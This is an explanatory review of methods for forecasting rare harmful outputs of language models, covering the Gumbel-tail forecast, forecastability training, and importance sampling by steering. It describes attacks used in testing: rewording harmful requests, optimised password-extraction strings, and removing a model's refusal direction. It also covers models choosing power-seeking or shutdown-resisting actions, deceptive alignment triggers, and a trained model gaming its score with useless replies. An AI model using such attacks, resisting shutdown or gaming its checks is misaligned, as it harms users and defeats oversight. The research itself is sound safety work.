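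The dependence between two measures matters far more when an alarm requires both to be extreme together. If two monitors each flag one harmless case in 1,000, they both flag one in a million when they are independent, but up to one in 1,000 when their extremes coincide. The mobile network detector raises an alarm only if requests are unusually frequent and unusually few of them lead to a completed connection. In the main test, this combination removed every false alarm without missing an attack. But the researchers had generated failed connections at random within each fifteen-minute block, with no extra failures in the busiest seconds. On a real base station, a harmless rush of requests could also cause connections to fail, which would cross both thresholds at once and raise a false alarm.

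## Forecasting the riskiest query in language model experiments

Most of the monitors described so far score how unusual or suspicious a case looks. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that instead scores how likely a query is to make a language model fail. It uses the scores of a few hundred queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of tens of thousands is to cause a failure, even if none of the few hundred did.

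### Measuring risk before anything has gone wrong

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a query, p, is the probability that a single answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Suppose a developer sends two queries once each and gets two refusals. A pass-or-fail test would score the queries the same, even if p is one in a hundred for the first and one in a billion for the second. Their elicitation probabilities show that the first is ten million times more likely to produce a harmful answer each time it is sent.

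Small but non-zero elicitation probabilities seem to be common even in models trained to refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

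An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not, and a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests by mistake. But the same judge flagged only 18% of the requests to Olmo. Unless it misclassified Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's, most of the 74% reflects harmful answers.

A developer can estimate p by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones, but this takes a very large number of samples when p is small. Alternatively, the developer can pick one specific harmful answer and calculate its exact probability. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes one pass through the model and works even when p is one in a trillion. But the calculation covers only one wording,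 and a harmful answer can take many forms.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. As p rises towards 1, −log p shrinks towards zero and ψ rises without limit. They then take the ten highest scores in the fit set and estimate, for each one, the share of all queries that score higher. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, who worked this out from the published graph, the ith highest of m scores gets a share of i/(m + 1). The last step is to fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

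log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the limiting distribution for maxima with ξ = 0.

Each tenfold increase in n raises ψ by the same amount, and so divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.0001. Between these two levels −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Extending the line means dividing by 1.5 again at each step:

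| One query in | −log p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would typically find a highest failure probability p of about 0.0001, but the line predicts a query with p near 0.017 among the next 100,000.

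Because ψ takes the logarithm twice, extending it in a straight line always gives a p below 1. In the example, p rises a hundredfold between the first two rows. If the developer extended log p in a straight line instead, p would reach 1 at one query in 100,000 and 100 at one in a million, which is impossible for a probability.

This is the peaks-over-threshold method from the earlier sections, with the tail index fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify that choice partly by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but the limit theorems allow two other types of tail. The line also implies that, with enough queries, some query will work almost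 every time. If safety training had capped p at 0.01 for every possible query, the forecast in the example would be too high from about one in 100,000 onwards.

The ten scores cover only a tenfold range of rarity, such as from one in 100 to one in 1,000, however large the fit set is. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In the example, moving the slope by that much in either direction changes the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 0.017 to either 0.002 or 0.065.

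Schwarzer and Niekum show that this way of fitting also tends to forecast too high. With a fit set of 1,000 queries, the method plots the highest score as if one query in 1,001 exceeded it. The true fraction varies from sample to sample, but its average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The line therefore rises too steeply, though overestimating is the better error for a safety forecast.

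### Three measures of deployment risk

The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries in deployment. The forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, but the highest p varies between deployments, so even a perfect forecast would often miss. If the line in the example were exact, the highest p among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.006 and 0.12 in 95% of deployments.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which p is above a chosen level, such as 0.5. The forecast is 1/n, where n is the value at which the line reaches that level. In the example, one query in 2.6 million has a p above 0.1, and one in 2.4 billion has a p above 0.5. This measure suits cases where a query matters only if it routinely produces the behaviour.

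The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues use simulation to forecast aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query produces a failure. They give each simulated query a random rank. If the rank is in the top 1/m, they read the query's p from the fitted line. Otherwise, they read it from the fit set. In the example, a million queries have an average aggregate risk of about 74%, although the riskiest of them would typically have a p of only about 0.065. A developer who cannot accept even one failure should therefore look at aggregate risk first.

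### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The main experiments covered 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries from one set of instructions. The researchers calculated the probability that each query would produce one specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the two base models from which Anthropic had built them. They split the queries into separate fit sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast of the worst-query risk with the highest probability in the deployment set.

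For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to all the values of ψ in the fit set, which amounts to a lognormal distribution for −log p. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The Gumbel-tail method had a mean error of 1.7, against 2.4 for the lognormal fit. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal forecasts. The main figure in the summary for general readers, 86% within a factor of ten, applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

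If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably had little practical importance. A 20% error in −log p changes p by a factor of 2.5 when p is 0.01, but by a factor of 10,000 when p is 10⁻²⁰, and the probability of one exact wording can easily be that small. The average difference between the forecast and actual p was less than 0.02 for both methods. Forecast accuracy on such tiny probabilities is therefore weak evidence for or against the method.

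Averaging over the deployment sizes shows how much a larger fit set helps:

| Queries in the fit set | Mean error, Gumbel-tail | Mean error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Part of the improvement comes from extrapolating less far. But the error also falls when the deployment set stays 100 times as large as the fit set, from 2.15 with 100 fit queries to 1.84 with 200 and 1.71 with 500. The line always uses ten scores, so less noise can't be the reason. More likely, the tail becomes straighter further out, as Jones and colleagues suggest. The lognormal fit barely improves, because adding ordinary queries only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong curve.

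These averages come from fewer independent trials than they seem to. A deployment set of 90,000 queries uses nearly all the queries on a topic, so there is only one forecast of that size for each model and topic. The researchers also reused the same queries for every other combination of sizes.

The advantage over the lognormal fit was much larger for behaviour frequency. Probabilities of whole answers were too small for this test, so the researchers used the probability of one key word, given that the model's answer had already begun in the harmful way. (An attacker could exploit this directly only on a service that lets users write the start of the model's reply.) The researchers forecast how often that probability would exceed levels from 0.1 to 0.9, for cases where fewer than one query in m exceeded the level. The mean error fell from 0.84 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 0.76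 with 1,000, or roughly a factor of six. The lognormal error rose from 3.31 to 4.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of several thousand. As with Siffer and colleagues' thresholds, a moderate error in the level becomes a much larger error in the frequency.

Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random fit sets halved the Gumbel-tail error again. This helps little in practice, because a developer with that many fit sets could pool them and extrapolate less.

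For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had a mean error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal fit. The error rose only from 1.14 for deployments of 10,000 queries to 1.36 for deployments of 500,000. But the larger deployments repeated queries from the same pool of 100,000, so they could not include any query rarer than those in the pool.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to have an expensive model write a few queries or a cheap model write many when searching for the riskiest one. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and fit set, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

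### Counting harmful answers directly

Developers care about whether a model gives useful harmful information in any words, and the probability of one exact answer is only a proxy for that. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word for the topic. Where fewer than ten queries had produced any such answer, they drew 500 answers per query. They included only topics on which no query in an initial sample of 100 had produced such answers more than half the time.

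The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47, a factor of three, under the assumption that the highest p in the fit set would remain the highest. The most useful cases for a developer are those where every query in the fit set had a p below 0.5 but some query in deployment exceeded it. The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. That figure covers only deployments where a query did exceed 0.5, so it doesn't measure how often the method would falsely predict that one will.

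This is the best evidence in the paper that the method works on realistic failures, but it covers only a short range of extrapolation. The deployment sets held 1,000 to 10,000 queries, so the smallest were no larger than the largest fit sets. Estimating p from 100 answers also adds noise that can look like a tail of risky queries. If 1,000 queries all had a true p of 0.01, the one with the most harmful answers would probably have five or six, giving an estimated p of 0.05 or 0.06. With 10,000 identical queries, the highest estimate would be higher still. Since the researchers measured the fit and deployment sets in the same way, we can't tell by comparing them how much of the growth was noise.

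### Choosing between two actions

In the third set of experiments, no one tried to misuse the model. Developers often give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that set its role and tone. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then asked the same model just over 100 questions, each offering a choice between two actions, one of which was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks that action under a given system prompt.

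The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest p differed from the actual values by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit. But many of these forecasts were easy because some prompt in the fit set had already made the model prefer the misaligned action. When no prompt in the fit set had done so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so most of the relative advantage disappeared. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined p across ten questions at a time, the lognormal fit had the smaller error, 0.056 compared with 0.073, although the Gumbel-tail method was still better on the logarithmic measure.

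The methods again differed clearly in forecasting behaviour frequency, the share of system prompts under which the model preferred the misaligned action. The researchers used only fit sets that contained no such prompt. The Gumbel-tail error was 1.05, or about a factor of eleven, and the lognormal error was 4.10. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two printed options may be a poor guide to what a model would do in an open-ended task.

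### How far the results reach

The experiments show that the highest elicitation probabilities often follow a pattern simple enough to forecast from a sample that contains no failure. Pass-or-fail testing can't make forecasts from such a sample. The experiments' forecasts extrapolated over as much as a 900-fold increase in queries and could be checked against a known answer.

No one has checked the method against a deployment with billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to a tenfold range by another factor of a million, although Jones and colleagues write that going further would require "only slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. Their summary compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from shallow readings. The comparison also illustrates a risk of extrapolation, since many lakes in summer have a layer where the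 temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above it give no sign of the change.

All the models date from 2024, and two of the four in the main test were base models without safety training. Nearly all the queries were synthetic, and those on each topic came from one model following one set of instructions, which probably gave them a smoother tail than real traffic has. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies between the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer can learn little about one set of prompts from a line fitted to another set. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that, for the same model, the estimated probability of runaway or repetitive answers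 varied substantially with how they generated the prompts.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the topic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p was five in a trillion, but the most harmful rewording had a p of 0.0015. A fit set with a single standard wording of each request would miss most of this variation.

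The fit and deployment sets always came from the same pool of queries, so the tests included no attacker who learned from refusals and no change in users, though real traffic does change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one form of cheating was 21 times more common than predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's working environment well enough.

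That approach uses far more realistic queries than Jones and colleagues did, but it works by counting failures. Its stated detection limit for a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day could have 30,000 failures daily, so a developer would still need to extrapolate to estimate the rate of rarer failures. Later tests of the Gumbel-tail method on real prompts found that its forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum report this for all eleven models they tried.

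### An alarm on the highest score so far

Jones and colleagues propose, but do not test, a way for developers to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk: track the highest elicitation probability seen in live traffic and extrapolate from it using the fitted line. In their worked example, one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1. If 100,000 relevant queries arrive each day, the average wait for such a query is 26 days. But, as with any return level, there is a 63% chance that one appears within that time. To keep the chance below 5%, the developer would have to act after little more than a day.

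The same calculation gives an alarm threshold, because the highest of n independent queries scores above z with probability

1 − (1 − S(z))^n.

If the developer set the alarm at p = 0.017, the forecast for 100,000 queries, it would sound in 63% of periods with that many queries even if nothing had changed. To reduce that chance to 1%, S(z) has to be about one in 10 million, which puts the threshold at p = 0.16. An alarm at that level would mean that an unlikely query had arrived, that users had begun sending riskier queries, or that the fitted line was wrong from the start. With only ten scores, the third possibility is serious. If the true slope is one standard error worse than the fitted slope, the 1% chance becomes 16%.

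Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 reworded requests and found that scores from 30% of them gave good predictions of the highest scores among the rest. This was an easy test, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first and contained other wordings of the same requests.

The developer also needs a fixed limit on p, set independently of the line, because a query that works one time in ten is dangerous even if the forecast predicted it. Here the score measures danger directly, as a river gauge does, so a high score is worth investigating in itself.

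The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Calculating the probability of one fixed answer takes one extra pass through the model per query, but drawing 100 answers to each of 100,000 daily queries would add ten million answers a day. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, or using importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding more precise estimates of p into their forecast. A developer could score a random 1% of traffic instead, but then the riskiest query of the day would have a 99% chance of going unscored. The developer could still use the sample to refit the line and check whether the tail had moved, with n in the formula set to the number of queries scored. The record high score can never fall, so the developer would have to start a new record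 with each new version of the model.

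## Why forecasts miss rare kinds of failure, and two remedies

The Gumbel-tail method works only if the scores of the riskiest inputs in deployment fall on the line through the ten highest scores in the fit set. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out how the forecast errs when scores depart from that line, and proposed training the model to keep them on it. Other researchers avoid extrapolating by deliberately making failures common and then correcting the count to account for this.

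### Three parts of a forecast error

Take the forecast of the highest score in deployment and subtract the actual value. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large fit set and a smooth enough tail, the result is approximately

T + C − G.

T is noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from a rare kind of input that the fit set lacks. A positive total means the forecast was too high, which is the safer mistake.

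The noise arises because nobody knows how rare each of the ten highest scores is. In units of the tail's slope (the rise in score when inputs become about 2.7 times rarer), the noise has the same distribution for every model. Its average is positive, partly because of the plotting bias described earlier. On an exactly straight tail, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the fit set equals the expected highest score in a deployment 460 times as large. A developer can remove this bias by plotting the scores at slightly different positions, but the random scatter is larger. With 44 inputs in the fit set and 891 in deployment, the bias is 1 unit and the standard deviation is about 3 units.

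Curvature can bias the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because scores then rise more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail is heavier. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution instead of a straight line can reduce this part of the error.

The gap G is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low. Suppose a share ε of inputs belongs to a rare, risky kind. The chance that m fit inputs include none of them while N deployment inputs include at least one is

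(1 − ε)^m·[1 − (1 − ε)^N] ≈ e^(−mε)·(1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one query in 10,000 is of the rare kind, a developer who tests 1,000 queries before a deployment of 100,000 has a 90% chance of being in this position. The line in the earlier example predicted a highest elicitation probability of 0.017 for a deployment of this size, which is about 30 times too low if the rare queries succeed half the time. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the scores on common queries may contain no information about the rare ones.

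The forecast is also unreliable when the rare kind is just common enough to appear in the fit set. If it occurs in one query in 1,000, a fit set of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing none and a 37% chance of containing exactly one, and that single score can change the slope of the fitted line.

### Forecasts on real prompts

To test the method on prompts that people actually wrote, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was based on the probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested eleven openly available models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from the Gemma 3 family, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they forecast the highest score from a random draw of 44 prompts, and repeated this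 for 200 draws.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 for the Gemma model with one billion parameters to a factor of 246 for the one with 27 billion. The shortfall did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was a factor of 55 for the smallest Gemma model and 19 for the largest Qwen model.

These factors overstate the usual error, because each comes from the deployment size with the worst result for that model. The fit sets were also very small, with only 44 scores each. The ten highest scores are nearly a quarter of the sample, so the line describes fairly ordinary prompts. A curved tail could produce the same shortfall as a missing kind of prompt. The test shows that the forecast can be far too low on real prompts, but it doesn't separate these two causes.

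Jones and colleagues had found the opposite, with most forecasts too high. Their synthetic queries probably contained fewer rare kinds of failure than real prompts do, and their fit sets were larger. With little curvature and no missing kind of failure, only the upward bias from noise remains.

A further experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum suggests that forecast error depends heavily on the size of the fit set. They similarly scored about 121,000 flagged or toxic WildChat prompts with the smallest Qwen model, and made each deployment set ten times as large as the fit set. The average forecast was 2.5 units too low with 1,000 fit prompts, 0.35 too high with 5,000, and 3.4 too high with 25,000. The last figure is somewhat inflated because they drew the 250,000 deployment prompts, with repeats, from a pool half that size, which limited how high the top score could be. With 5,000 fit prompts,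 forecasts of a reply's length, its toxicity rating and how improbable its average word was were also too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores approach an upper limit in deployment while the fitted line continues past it, though their checks were inconclusive.

A developer therefore can't count on the forecasts to overestimate risk when they are wrong. The same method can give a forecast that is too low with one fit set and too high with a larger one from the same prompts.

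### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Since no forecaster can learn about a rare kind of input from common inputs that carry no information about it, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. Their training repeats these steps:

1. Take a large collection of inputs and split it at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set.
2. Score the inputs, fit the line to the highest scores in the fit set, and extend it.
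3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

The quantity that training reduces, the forecastability loss, is

L = Σ_j w_j·(F_j − Y_j)².

Y_j is the jth highest score in the deployment set, and F_j is the line's forecast for it. In a deployment set of N inputs, the jth highest score roughly estimates the highest score among N/j inputs, so the developer can use one set to check the forecast at many deployment sizes. The weights w_j make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

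The random split has to change at every step. When the researchers kept it fixed, the model learned to raise the scores of the particular inputs in the fit set, which improved the forecast only in training.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming worse, because if it fails on almost everything, its highest score is easy to predict. In one test without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To discourage this, the researchers add an improving-only mask, which lets a score influence the update only when the change would lower that score. Some scores can still rise, because they all depend on the same parameters and lowering one can raise another. A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

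### The password game and the gridworld

The main language model test is a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt is an attempt to extract it. The score depends on the probability that the model's next token is the password. Most prompts come from four families of moderately difficult attacks, but about one in 300 ends in a string of characters that an automated search optimised to break the model. A fit set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 almost always has at least one. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

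In the other test, which involves no language, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The score is its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible route. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps and the rest have none, so a fit set of 96 layouts usually has no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 has about three layouts with them.

Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with simply training the model to lower its risk scores, and with calibration, which leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to the forecast. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error.

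| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Under 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimization | Under 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk minimization, then calibration | Under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | About 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, then calibration | About 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to less than two. In the gridworld, forecastability training alone improved the forecast no more than direct risk minimization did, but it raised the average return more (27% compared with 18%) and cut the worst regret further.

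The password result is less useful than it looks, because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ will never happen in practice, so it hardly matters whether the forecast is off by a factor of two or a million. Direct risk minimization was already enough for a developer concerned only with leaks.

Forecastability training did have the advantage of leaving the model usable. In a test with 16 ordinary prompts, its models answered 14 to 16 normally, depending on the run, while the models trained by direct risk minimization answered between zero and nine normally.

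A first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. That model leaked the password on many prompts, so failures were not rare and the original forecast was already fairly good. The training was also too short. With a stricter system prompt and new attacks, the squared error fell by an average factor of at least 131 at each of four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the factor in individual runs ranged from 6 to 3,820.

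Both main tests used exact scores, which a developer would rarely have. In the gridworld, the researchers also tried scoring each layout by the average return over a few sampled attempts. With 16 attempts per layout, the squared error fell by a factor of about 30. With one attempt, the error still fell by a factor of 6.5, but the agent's average return dropped from 0.76 to 0.16.

### Changing the model as little as possible

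A developer may want a better forecast without a different model, for instance to avoid repeating other safety tests. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also tested a minimal-change version. It replaces the mask with a rule that lets a score rise back towards its original value and penalises any rise beyond that. It also penalises large changes in the spread of the highest scores.

The spread matters because squeezing the highest scores together makes any forecast of them more accurate, even if the tail is no straighter. This explains much of the original method's success. In a harder version of the password game, training with the mask cut the squared error by a factor of 185. But after the researchers adjusted for the narrower spread, the error was five times larger than before training. They caution that other adjustments would give different figures, but the direction of the change is clear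 enough.

The minimal-change version gave smaller gains than the 60-fold figure, but they mostly remain after the adjustment. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halves the typical error. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The highest probability of a leak fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of 44.5. This is the best evidence that training can straighten a natural tail.

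Each of the 40 WildChat sets still contained at least one prompt whose probability of an offensive opening rose, in the worst case by a factor of ten. The highest score in a set can fall while lower scores rise, so a developer would need to check more than the maximum.

### When the score improves and the model gets worse

A model trained against a score can improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure. This happened in Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt with WildChat prompts. Across four model sizes, the squared forecast error fell by average factors of 5 to 326, and the highest probability of an offensive opening fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But when they read some replies from three of the four sizes, they found that none of the 16 ordinary prompts they tried produced a usable answer, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks.

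The penalty on changes to ordinary behaviour had missed this because it applied to the wrong token. These models can write out their reasoning before they reply. The penalty covered the token that opens the reasoning, while the risk score covered the first token of a reply given without reasoning. The numbers the researchers were monitoring therefore looked acceptable. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. In the minimal-change runs, they moved the penalty to the first token of the reply.

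They also audited the password models with measurements not used in training. A model could lower its score by starting with a harmless word and then leaking the password, so they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. Neither the version with forecastability training nor the one with direct risk minimization leaked it in any reply. By the rule of three, either version's true leak rate on prompts like these could still be as high as one in 2,700, or somewhat higher because the replies came in groups from the same prompts.

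Another audit tested five forecasting methods not used in training, including a generalized Pareto fit. Their squared errors were 153 to 632 times smaller on the trained models than on the originals. The models had evidently not just adapted to one way of fitting the line. But a narrower spread would also reduce the errors of all five methods, so this audit can't show that the tail became straighter.

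### Making failures common and reweighting them

In importance sampling, the developer samples from an altered model that fails often and then corrects for the alteration. This avoids extrapolating to rare failures.

Let P(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x to a certain query, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

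p = Σ_x Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·h(x).

This is an average over answers from the altered model, so with k sampled answers x₁, …, x_k the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k)·Σ_i [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)]·h(x_i).

Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of one in 100,000 under the real model and one in ten under the altered one, and each is 10,000 times more likely under the altered model. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate will be about one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Reaching the same precision by counting the real model's failures would take more than five million answers.

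The method works less well in practice because the weights vary. The probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the ratio P/Q can differ enormously between two similar answers, and a few large weights may dominate the average. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the real model might give. If it almost never produces one type, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error.

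Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering. They record a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations as the model writes makes it more likely to comply. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the answers become less like the real model's and the weights become more uneven. To limit this, the researchers can blend the two models' probabilities, or use the steered model for only the first few tokens and the real model for the rest. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

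On the 313 harmful requests described earlier, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. It could estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. In a test of sycophancy and hallucination on ordinary but leading questions, the method's advantage was greater where the behaviour was rarer.

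The comparison can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. At that probability, 10,000 answers to a query contain about one harmful answer, and a single harmful answer is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out queries for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure. The method also gives much smaller values, down to a few in a trillion, but nobody has checked them by counting.

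The savings made Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment practical. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that they were real. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

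Rewording requests could therefore be an inexpensive way to widen a fit set. It adds more of the phrasings that users might choose for the kinds of request the developer already has.

### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

Angell and colleagues estimate how often one query produces a rare answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input produces a rare output when the model always gives its most likely next token. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and studied tokens that the models output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked its estimates against more than four billion random inputs.

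Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that trigger the output and weights each by how likely it was to occur. A second approach splits each of the model's internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs give n² artificial cases. Both did better than counting, and importance sampling did best.

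The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents low probability estimation as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in testing and badly later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search may never find the input that triggers such a model, so Hilton expects more from methods that examine its internals. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who shares the Center's agenda calls the paper a negative result, though not a conclusive one, because the method based on the Center's ideas lost to the baseline.

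There is reason to discount the ranking. Importance sampling estimates a probability of exactly zero when its search finds no triggering input, which happens often for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton measured errors on a scale where a zero counts as infinitely wrong, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who needed the estimates wouldn't know the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore uses a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

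The same paper introduces an estimator that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each of six steps keeps one in ten, the combined probability is one in a million. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, this estimator was more accurate than recombining activations in the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

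### What each remedy needs

Forecastability training needs a score for every input in collections as large as the deployment it simulates. A developer who already has those scores can read the worst case from them without a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be most useful when a developer must make many forecasts from small fit sets, for example as new kinds of task arrive. The training collections must also include the rare kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new layouts, but always with the same kinds of attack and trap as in training, so the results don't show that the method would improve forecasts for a kind of attack absent from training.

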